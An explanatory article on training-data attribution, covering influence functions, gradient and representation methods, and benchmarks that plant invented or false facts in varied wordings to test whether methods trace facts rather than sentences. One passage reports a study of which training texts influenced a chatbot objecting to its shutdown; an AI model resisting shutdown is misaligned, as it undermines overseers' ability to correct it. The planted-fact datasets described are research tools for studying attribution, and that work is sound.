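# Testing Whether Training-Data Attribution Can Trace Planted Facts Across Rewordings

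## What it means to trace a fact rather than a sentence

Training-data attribution scores each document in a model's training data by how much it contributed to a given output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set and returns a number for each training example. Researchers rank the documents by this number and use the top of the ranking to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and put a value on what a data owner supplied. Fact tracing is attribution for outputs that are factual statements. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) posed it as a distinct problem of identifying which training examples taught a language model a particular assertion.

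Different sentences can state the same fact. An encyclopedia and a private letter can give the same birthplace with hardly a word in common, and a model trained on both may give it in yet another wording. A method that returns only documents resembling the output may therefore miss most of the documents the model learned the fact from. To test this, researchers plant facts that no model could have learned elsewhere, state them in several wordings, and ask the model about them in a wording it was not trained on.

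### Training, loss and gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. Large models have billions of parameters.

The loss guides the adjustment. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. The loss on a document d with T tokens is the average over its tokens:

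L(d) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The gradient of this loss, ∇L(d), has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, which makes the document's tokens slightly more probable. When a model already predicts a token with near certainty, the token's loss and gradient are both close to zero. Researchers call this saturation, and it matters for attribution because most methods compute their scores from gradients.

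Pretraining is the first and longest run of such steps, over a broad collection of text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by going twice through 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens in all. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller, chosen set of documents. Experimenters usually plant their facts at this stage, where a training run takes little enough compute to repeat.

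### An invented example

Suppose that a person named Orla Venn was born in a town named Tarsk. Both names are invented, as is everything else in the example. A fine-tuning set contains, among many other documents, these four:

- Document 1: "Orla Venn was born in Tarsk."
- Document 2: "The glassblower Orla Venn, a native of Tarsk, opened a first workshop at nineteen."
- Document 3: "Tarsk is a small river port, and Orla Venn came into the world there in a flood year."
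- Document 4: "The birthplace of Ivo Marn is Quell."

After training, the experimenter gives the model the words "The birthplace of Orla Venn is" and measures the probability of "Tarsk" as the next word. This is a reworded query, since no document uses this wording to say where Venn was born. Documents 1 to 3 state the fact, so they are its proponents. The fact's redundancy N, the number of differently worded documents that state it, is three. Document 4 is a lexical distractor, because it copies the query's wording but has nothing to do with Venn.

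*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark built from the same parts, with up to 50 documents per fact and, in some versions, one distractor for every document that states a fact.

The meaning of "proponent" has shifted. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) coined the term in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* for any training example with a positive influence score. Chang and colleagues use it for the examples their method ranks highest. In tests with planted facts, it means a document that states the fact, regardless of its score.

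### The counterfactual question and the influence function

Most attribution methods are based on the counterfactual question of what the model would output if it had never trained on a given document. For Document 1, the direct way to answer this is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without, and compare the two probabilities of "Tarsk". This is called leave-one-out retraining. It needs a separate run for every document, which would mean 365 million runs for the web corpus just mentioned.

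The influence function replaces the second run with an estimate. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over n documents. Now give document d a small extra weight ε in that average. The best parameters shift slightly, and calculus gives the rate of the shift as −H⁻¹∇L(d), where H is a matrix explained below. The remaining step is to ask what the shift does to the loss on the query q, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. In the sign convention of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the result is

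I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document gradient ∇L(d) describes the push that the document exerts on the parameters. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. One document can hardly move the parameters in a steeply curved direction, because the rest of the training data holds them in place, but the same push moves them a long way in a flat direction. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains the result as a dot product in which the flattest directions get the most weight. For example, if both gradients have size 1 along two directions with curvatures 10 and 0.1, the steep direction adds 0.1 to the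 score and the flat one adds 10. Finally, the query gradient ∇L(q) picks out the parameter movements that matter for this answer.

A positive score means the document helped. Removing it corresponds to setting ε to −1/n, which should raise the loss on the query by about I(d, q)/n. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, so helpful documents get negative scores. Others estimate the effect of adding a document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that adding and removing are equivalent to a first approximation.

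The estimate may be less reliable for language models. Its derivation assumes a true minimum of the loss, with upward curvature in every direction, but neural networks have many equally good minima or flat valleys, and developers rarely train them to convergence. The usual fix is to add a constant to the curvature so that it can be inverted. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the formula then no longer estimates exactly the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues accept this and interpret their scores more locally, as describing a model that learns the document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Size is another problem, because for a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

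### The families of methods

The remedy that takes the least computation is to leave H out. Gradient-similarity methods take the dot product of the query and document gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up these dot products over several saved stages of training, each weighted by the step size at that stage. A training step on document d lowers the query's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product, so the sum estimates how much the document lowered that loss over training. Garima and colleagues preferred this to the leave-one-out question because deleting one of several near copies will probably change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. That concern applies directly to Orla Venn.

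A second family of methods keeps H but approximates it. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and represents that layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, which allowed Grosse and colleagues to score documents for a model with 52 billion parameters. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the network as if it were a logistic regression, a simple model for which good influence formulas exist. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also compresses gradients, then scales them all to the same length and reduces the components shared across a set of queries, such as those produced by a common question template.

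Methods based on internal representations use activations rather than gradients. RepSim, for instance, compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the query and of the document, on the assumption that texts with similar activations are related.

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the Venn example, Document 4 shares four words with the query and Document 1 only two. But "Orla" and "Venn" are far rarer than "birthplace" in a large training set, so BM25 would very likely rank Document 1 higher. BM25 doesn't use the model, so the ranking would be the same even if the model had never trained on either document. Researchers therefore use BM25 as a baseline for how much of the task word matching can do alone.

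These families of methods give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately well within a family, but agreement between families was low and varied with the task. A user who asks which documents influenced an answer will get a list that depends on the family chosen, and nothing in the lists shows which is right.

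### Why a method can match the string and miss the fact

If a training document contains the query and its answer word for word, almost any method will find it. The two texts share all their words, and the model processes them in nearly the same way, so their gradients and activations match too. Finding such a document is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace facts.

Rewording separates the ability to trace a fact from the ability to trace a sentence. *Select or Project?* (2026), a comparison of ways to shrink gradients for attribution, gives a reason to expect gradient methods to handle rewording. A document's gradient encodes how a training step on it would change the model, and a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original. A method that cannot rank the original above closely related texts therefore cannot give reliable rankings elsewhere, though passing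 this test does not show that it can.

Grosse and colleagues tested something close to this with an invented president. They computed how much various made-up training sentences would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as they preserved the meaning and put the name after the description. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its link to the office.

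This finding implies that Document 3, in which "Tarsk" precedes "Orla Venn", is the proponent an influence function is most likely to miss. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this is because a network starts processing the words it has already read in its lower layers and forms its detailed predictions in its upper layers, so what it learns about a name as context may sit in different parameters from what it needs to produce that name. They add that influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, and that full training might still let a model learn a fact in one word order and use it in another. A low score for Document 3 could therefore mean either that the method missed a source or that the model learned little from that document that it could use for this query.

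Gradients can also match on form when the content differs. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients. Different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine near 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a cosine near zero. Their gradients covered only the answers to question-and-answer pairs, so the result applies to documents about Orla Venn by analogy at best. Still, it is a reason to worry about Document 4, which has exactly the query's form.

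Whether attribution finds passages with related ideas or only shared wording depends on the model as well as the method. Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages that most influenced models on a dialogue in which a chatbot objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages merely shared short runs of tokens with the dialogue. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the dialogue but were related in theme. One was a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

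### Why ordinary text cannot settle the matter

When an attribution method is run on a real model, a reader can check whether the documents it returns state the fact, but can't see whether the model learned the fact from them. Park and colleagues call such inspection subjective and often unreliable.

Labels that mark which sentences state a fact don't necessarily show which sentences influenced the model. Chang and colleagues used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with labels marking the sentences that state each fact, about 2.5 per fact on average. In their experiments, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them once more. Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact but strengthened the model's general expectations about a type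 of relation, or about common names and places.

Indirect learning makes facts even harder to trace. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a model could learn from a sentence that states it or infer from one that mentions only Honolulu. In a large corpus, nobody can list every sentence from which a model could learn or infer a fact. And if the model knew the fact before fine-tuning, it makes no sense to look for the source among the fine-tuning documents.

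Planting a fact rules out most of these routes. Nothing outside Documents 1 to 3 connects Orla Venn with Tarsk, so a model that reliably completes the query must have learned the connection from at least one of them. Experimenters still do not know how much each document contributed, so they use two different tests.

The ranking test treats the documents that state the fact, Documents 1, 2 and 3, as the right answer. It scores every training document against the reworded query and checks whether those three rank highest, ahead of Document 4. The retraining check retrains the model without the documents the method identified and measures whether "Tarsk" has become less probable, both after the reworded query and after other phrasings of the same question. A method that identifies only Document 1 has found a true proponent, but the retrained model may still answer "Tarsk" because Documents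 2 and 3 remain in the training set.

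## How facts are planted and their wording varied

Building a test with planted facts requires making the source unique and wording the documents so that the query's words alone do not lead to them. Researchers have built such test sets since 2022. They concentrated on making the source unique in the early sets and put more work into the wording in those from 2026.

### Making the source unique

Akyürek and colleagues described the basic method, which they call novel fact injection. The experimenter finds facts that a pretrained model does not know, turns each one into training examples, and fine-tunes the model until it has memorised them. Because the experimenter made each example from a particular fact, they know from the start which examples are that fact's proponents.

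They used this method to build FTRACE, a benchmark in two halves. One half, FTRACE-TREx, contains real facts from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia article summaries in which each sentence's facts are annotated as a subject, a relation and an object. For every annotated fact, they made two fill-in-the-blank exercises from the sentence, one hiding the subject and the other hiding the object, which produced 1,560,453 training examples. The 31,479 queries come from another dataset, LAMA, which states the same facts in template sentences such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". A query has 83 proponents on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately.

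The model, mT5, was pretrained on text that included all of Wikipedia, so the experimenters could not treat the TREx facts as new to it. They instead counted a fact as novel if the correct answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its top prediction afterwards. They fine-tuned on all the TREx examples, including those for facts the model already predicted correctly, so this filter affects only which queries enter the test. Fine-tuning raised accuracy over the full set of queries from 24.3% to 47.4%.

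This filter can't show that the fine-tuning sentences were the only source of a fact. If the right answer was the model's fourth guess beforehand, the model had nearly learned the fact already, and a few TREx sentences may only have moved that answer to first place. The model would then have learned much of the fact from pretraining documents that the attribution method never examines. Facts that a model can infer from other facts, such as Obama's birth in Hawaii, cause a similar problem. The TREx sentences and the LAMA templates also often share words, which favours BM25 for reasons unrelated to how the model learned the fact. Akyürek and colleagues added the other half of the benchmark to deal with all three problems.

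FTRACE-Synth consists of facts about 5,000 numbered entities, each with four names. The fourth entity appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". The experimenters linked the entities at random through 37 relations from TREx and wrote one paraphrase of each relation, such as "passed away in" for "died in". A fact can take 32 forms, because each of its two entities has four names and its relation has two templates. A typical query is "entity-3300 was written in ___", and its answer is "entity-CMXCVII". Each training example contains two of the 50,000 facts, and varying the pairings and blanks produces 3,190,000 examples. The 10,000 queries cover 5,000 facts in two forms each and have 62 proponents on average.

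mT5 answered none of these queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. Because the links are random, the model also can't infer one fact from the others. But hardly any real text resembles a sentence in which one numbered entity "was written in" another, so results on this half may not carry over to ordinary facts.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false answers about real people and places. A model that gives one of these false answers very probably learned it from the fine-tuning examples that contain it, whereas it may have learned a correct answer in pretraining. The researchers took short factual prompts from an existing dataset and drew up 20 swaps, such as Google for Microsoft, guitar for piano, and FIFA for NATO. For each swap, they collected the prompts whose true answer was the original entity, set aside a tenth of them as test questions, and put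 the false answer into half of the rest. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set had 5,473 examples, of which roughly 1,240 contain a false answer.

In one illustration, the training prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" has the false answer "Canada" in place of "Italy". The model also answers "Canada" to the test prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in". The training example and the test prompt with its answer share only "Canada" and the word "in", so BM25 has very little word overlap to match. The altered examples taught the model a general tendency to answer "Canada" where the truth is "Italy". Tracing that tendency is a fair test of attribution, but it isn't quite fact tracing, because the altered example is about a cheese and doesn't state the model's claim about Ferrero's death.

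The smaller models also learned few of the false answers. After fine-tuning, Pythia-1B gave the planted answer to 9.1% of the test questions, Llama-3.2-1B to 13.6% and the larger Llama-3.1-8B to 43.6%. Without the planted examples, the rates were 2.3%, 0.8% and 1.9%, so up to a quarter of Pythia's false answers might have occurred anyway. Jiao and colleagues traced only the false answers that a model gave in all five of its test runs, so for the two smaller models the benchmark covers a small minority of the planted answers. The rates are probably low partly because half of the training examples for each entity still give the true answer, which the model may also have learned in pretraining.

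### Breaking the link between wording and content

Even if only one document contains the fact, a search engine can find that document when the query repeats its words. Test builders can reword the documents and the query, and they can also add documents that look relevant but do not contain the fact.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, planted facts and varied their wording in a benchmark called FakeWiki. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 wrote its 3,537 encyclopedia articles, each up to 500 words long, about invented people, places, events and other things. A language model judged from each title whether the subject existed, and Li and colleagues discarded articles whose subjects it judged to be real. They also removed near-copies. Each remaining article has five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five words. Li and colleagues then trained nine openly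 available models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants but not on the questions.

The variants are of three kinds. This table shows what they might look like for Orla Venn, the invented glassblower from Tarsk:

| Document | Possible content | Counts as a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The glassblower Orla Venn, a native of Tarsk, opened a first workshop at nineteen." | Yes |
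| Paraphrase | "Orla Venn came from Tarsk and was running a glass workshop by the age of nineteen." | Yes |
| Retro-generated document | An article about bridge design with "Tarsk" hidden in a footnote | Yes |
| Anti-document | "The glassblower Orla Venn opened a first workshop at nineteen." | No |

A language model writes each retro-generated document from the five questions and answers rather than from the article. The model is prompted to invent an unrelated topic, write about it, and hide the meaning of each answer once in an inconspicuous place, such as a footnote, a figure caption or even an acrostic. This is meant to defeat a keyword search based on the original wording.

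An anti-document is a copy of the article edited just enough that it no longer contains a correct answer to any of the five questions. It keeps the topic's name and most of the text, so it misleads methods that only find documents on the right topic, while lexical distractors mislead methods that rely on the form of the question.

Li and colleagues also varied the queries. They asked each question in its original form and in four transformed versions:

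- **Obfuscation** replaces at least half of the important nouns, verbs and adjectives with unrelated words and records the replacements.
- **Role-play** puts the question into a frame, such as an internal memo or a historian's field notes.
- **Noise injection** puts unrelated filler sentences in front of the question.
- **Indirect prompting** rewrites the question as, for example, a hypothetical scenario, a satire or a riddle.

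Existing test sets differ in their facts, models, wording and queries all at once. Yu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to explain why BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Their benchmark, CATT, therefore generates many versions of a training set, changing one property at a time: the redundancy N, the number of facts, or the presence of lexical distractors. They use Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

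One of CATT's two tasks, Function Bindings, makes the source unique by adding new words to the model's vocabulary. Each fact concerns a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value. For instance, f7 returns v7 for every whole number. The matching digits only help the experimenters, because the model receives each name as a single token with random starting values, not as a string of characters. No pretraining document can have mentioned f7, because the token did not exist then.

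Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents one at a time, each between 109 and 170 words long. They come in seven genres: a technical reference page, a developer's guide, an annotated test file, a beginner's tutorial, a mathematical treatment, an interactive programming session and a cheat sheet. A function's first seven documents cover all seven genres. Each document has to present the fact in at least two ways, for example in prose and in a table. An automatic check rejected any document that gave a wrong value or contained the phrase "the output of", which Yu and colleagues reserved for the queries. A document, its query and a distractor look like this:

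- **Training document (cheat sheet):** A table gives v7 as the result for the inputs −91 and 648. Below it are a one-line definition, a few lines of Python code, and the question "What does f7(648) produce?" with the answer that it yields v7.
- **Query:** "The output of f7(67) is", with v7 as the correct next token.
- **Lexical distractor:** "The output of g7(31) is v7."

The query's input is also new to the model, because the fact documents never use the numbers from 1 to 100 as inputs. To answer correctly, the model has to apply what it learned about f7 to an unfamiliar number in an unfamiliar sentence.

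The distractor is harder to reject than the one in the Orla Venn example, which shared only its form with the query, because this one also ends in the right answer, as if Document 4 had read "The birthplace of Ivo Marn is Tarsk." CATT's distractors are also much shorter than its fact documents (about 12 tokens versus roughly 250), which matters for methods that average a score over a document's length.

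CATT's other task, Rule Routings, plants rules. Each rule sends a category of objects to a queue called Cedar or Birch, depending on one of four properties. In one rule, luggage goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. A document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. The query describes a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap and asks which queue it should go to. Documents about luggage use words such as "suitcase" and "satchel", while "valise" and "holdall" appear only in queries. The four properties have 16 possible combinations, and every query uses one of the eight that the documents leave out.

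To vary the wording, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 28 statements of each rule, ranging from terse notes to careful policy paragraphs. In a second call, they gave a model each statement by itself and asked where an object with the deciding property should go. They discarded a statement if the answer was wrong or unclear, or if the statement contained a reserved word or did not name both queues. Without this check, a paraphrase that garbled the rule would still count as a proponent, and an attribution method would be penalized for ignoring a document that taught the model nothing useful.

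The versions of CATT are nested. The five documents for a fact at N = 5 are also the first five at N = 10, and the training set with 25 facts is part of the one with 50. Differences between versions are therefore never due to one happening to have clearer documents. With 50 facts, the Function Bindings sets grow from 50 documents at N = 1 to 2,500 at N = 50, and distractors double these numbers.

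Raising N adds new wordings of each fact but also reduces how often the model reads each wording. Without distractors, every training run lasts about 1,000 steps, so the model reads each document 200 times at N = 1 but only four times at N = 50. The total number of readings per fact stays near 200. A difference between results at N = 1 and N = 50 could therefore come from either the added wordings or the reduced repetition.

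### Names and templates that survive rewording

A reworded question must still identify its subject, which limits how much the wording can change. In Function Bindings, the token f7 occurs in the query and in every document about f7, and nowhere else. In Rule Routings, "valise" replaces "suitcase", but the example query still contains "torn", "locked", "heavy" and "red strap". Each rule has its own set of property words, so these words identify the right documents. BM25 therefore finds nearly all the proponents in both tasks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs test sets without this shortcut. Rule Routings also has no distractors, because a convincing one would have to share a rule's distinct property words.

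FakeWiki has a similar weakness. Its anti-documents keep the topic's name, and the paraphrasing prompt does not require a new one, so the rare, invented name remains an excellent search term. The anti-documents should penalise a method that relies on the name, but the scoring reduces the penalty because a method succeeds if at least one valid source is among its first ten results. It could rank the anti-document first, ahead of a paraphrase with the same name, and still get full marks.

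FTRACE-Synth disguises names more than the others do, because "entity-4" and "IV-entity" share no numeral. Akyürek and colleagues split text into words only at spaces, so BM25 treats "entity-2686" and "2686-entity" as unrelated words. If the text were also split at hyphens, BM25 would match the number in both. Some of BM25's disadvantage on FTRACE-Synth may therefore come from how the text was split, and that part would not show that word matching is useless there.

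Some queries also repeat the wording of a training example, because there are only two templates per relation and four names per entity. For example, one FTRACE-Synth query begins "MMMDLXXVI-entity's diplomacy with", and a training example that states the same fact begins with exactly these words. The two differ only in the form of the answer, so the query does not reword this training example.

Rule Routings has the same problem at high redundancy. A rule can have up to 50 documents but has at most 28 statements, or fewer if some fail the check, so statements have to recur. All the documents for a rule also share some stock sentences and the same eight worked cases, in a different order. Fifty documents therefore contain far fewer than fifty independent wordings.

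In FakeWiki, the role-play and noise conditions surround the question with other text, which makes it harder to find but keeps every word that could lead to the source. Only obfuscation and indirect prompting change the question's wording.

### Wrong labels and other routes to the answer

A ranking test depends on an accurate list of proponents. The annotations in TREx are partly automatic, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that some are wrong. One of their queries is "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with "piano" as the answer. One of its listed proponents is a sentence about a prize-winning fantasia the composer wrote for piano. This makes it plausible that Leighton played the instrument, but the fact is not stated in the sentence.

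The opposite error, leaving out of the list a document that taught the model the fact, appears to be more serious. When Yu and colleagues removed every labelled proponent of 50 FTRACE-TREx facts and retrained, accuracy on those facts fell by only nine percentage points. The model evidently learned most of what it needed from other documents. A method that ranks those documents highly may correctly identify what taught the model the fact and still score badly on the test.

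FakeWiki's labels are doubtful in three places:

- **Retro-generated documents may not state the fact.** The prompt forbids mentioning the question and requires the rest of the article to stay on its unrelated topic. "Tarsk" in a footnote about bridges, with no mention of Orla Venn, can't teach a model where Venn was born, yet the document counts as a valid source.
- **Paraphrases may lose the answer.** The prompt asks the writer to keep the main ideas, and a paraphrase can do that while dropping a minor detail that one of the five questions asks about.
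- **Anti-documents may be the real source.** The editing prompt allows changing a fact as well as deleting it, and the variants are part of the training text. If a model repeats an altered detail, the anti-document taught it that answer, but the test always counts anti-documents as wrong.

These problems matter less for Li and colleagues' purpose, which is to give a human auditor a short list of documents that support an answer. They caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

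CATT's labels are cleaner, but its distractors may still help the model produce the right answer. Training on "The output of g7(31) is v7" probably makes v7 somewhat more likely after "The output of", whichever function follows, even though the distractor contains no information about f7. If it does, a method that estimates influence is correct to give the distractor some credit, though not to rank it above the documents that define f7.

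The designs also differ in how well they exclude guessing. FakeWiki's filter checks only titles, so an invented article can still contain answers that a model could guess. In Rule Routings, the unmodified Qwen model already gets 50% right, because there are two possible answers and it almost always picks the queue named first in the question. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the rule, so Yu and colleagues also test whether the answer changes when the deciding property changes. They left N = 1 (one document per rule) out of this task's attribution tests because models trained that way did little better than chance.

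Function Bindings gives the strongest guarantee of a unique source, but it is the least natural of the modern designs. Fine-tuning on it also damages the model considerably. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained at N = 10 fell from 49.5% accuracy to 31.5%, and to 19.7% with distractors. The gradient methods in Yu and colleagues' experiments may also miss part of the new knowledge. They use only the small matrices added to the network for training, but training also adjusts the values that represent the new tokens, and the model may store some of the link between f7 and v7 in those values.

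## Whether the model learned the fact or only the sentence

A ranking test with perfect labels can still be useless if the model did not learn the facts in it. Suppose a fine-tuning set gives Orla Venn's birthplace only in the sentence "Orla Venn was born in Tarsk", repeated many times. The model may learn to complete "Orla Venn was born in" with near certainty, yet give "Tarsk" no more probability than any other town after "The birthplace of Orla Venn is". The model can't answer the reworded query, so no document taught it to. An attribution method will still rank the documents, but a low score for that ranking would not be evidence about the method's quality.

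Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on when training on a statement lets a model use the fact in it. Few of them concern attribution, but they show what to check before running an attribution test.

### Memorising a biography without learning its facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning had already trained the models on the question format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain their wrong answers.

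With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when reading the biographies, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model that read each biography 1,350 times also failed. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
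| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that a person with Anya Briar Forger's birth date, birth city and university works at Meta, but had not linked Meta to her name. A question that contains only her name would then give the model too little information to answer. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences shuffled, the classifiers could predict all six details before the first of them appeared.

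A planted fact may have the same problem if it always comes late in a document, after the same details. Rewording the sentences without changing their order may not prevent this.

Documents about other people also matter. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people several biographies, the models became much better at answering questions about the rest, who still had one each. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training data, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. A model's ability to answer a question about Orla Venn may therefore depend partly on documents that never mention Venn, even though a ranking test counts those documents as wrong answers.

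Later work supports varying the training text but is less pessimistic about memorised sentences. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated fact sentence with training on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications. Repetition left a large accuracy gap on separately written questions, and varied examples narrowed it to three or four points. But *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that models that have memorised facts by rote can learn to use them after further training on a small subset of those facts with meaningful prompts. A fact that a model can only recite may become usable after more training, so the learning check has to use the same model as the attribution test.

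### Facts that work in only one direction

Training on many wordings of a fact may not help if they all put its two halves in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and after it in another set. They then asked the model about the facts in new wordings.

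When the question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. The score for descriptions is lower partly because they are harder to match exactly than names. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% or less. For facts the model had learned with the name first, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. As far as Berglund and colleagues could measure, the model had learned nothing that helped it answer the reversed question.

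Influence functions tend to give low scores to documents like Document 3, which mentions Tarsk before Venn. The reversal curse suggests that these scores may be right, because the model learns little from such documents that helps it answer this query. An experimenter could check by training a model on documents that all use Document 3's order and asking it for Venn's birthplace. If the model can't answer, Document 3 should not count as a source for this query, even though it states the fact.

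The result also depends on how the model is trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. In a model trained this way, Document 3 might be a source after all.

### Planting facts during pretraining

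Fine-tuning concentrates the planted documents in a short run, whereas pretraining spreads them among much other text. Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind TrackStar, studied pretraining in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, from saved stages and inserted passages about invented entities. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and others appeared only once.

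One study measured the probability of a target phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from a training passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage. Each time the model trained on the passage, the probability rose for all three kinds and then gradually fell. It rose most for the copied sentence and least for the combined one. When the model trained on paraphrases of the passage instead, the gap between the copied sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared.

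Surprisingly, identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on every kind of sentence. But the model usually forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two groups had reached similar levels. In the latest of the three saved stages, though, the model forgot the paraphrased sentence equally fast in both groups.

The effect of repetition carried over to new wordings here, which seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, but the two studies tested for this differently. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues recorded any rise in probability, even one too small to change the model's answer. Their paraphrases also kept much of the original sentence's structure and ended in the same phrase, so they were an easier test than a question that contains only a name.

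*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of models for such comparisons. It includes pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on ordinary web text, and the other was also trained on inserted biographies, book passages and test questions. Each of these texts was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appear zero times serve as controls, and the model trained only on web text shows what the other could have answered without the insertions.

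With only 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy when the query included the rest of the biography. It was much less accurate when the query gave only the name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies. At high repetition, the larger of these models answered more accurately from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

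Paraphrasing did not always work. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, still failed to answer the original questions. Some examples from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, appeared as multiple-choice questions in training but as sentences with a blank in testing. For these examples, more copies in training lowered accuracy. A smaller model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end. A document can therefore state a fact clearly, and the model can learn it for a while, without the final model retaining it.

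### Improvement without the fact

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) shows how comparing a model's answers before and after training can mislead us about which facts it learned. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each one, and turn the sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents and tried to answer them without seeing the documents. Their tests used only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer this way.

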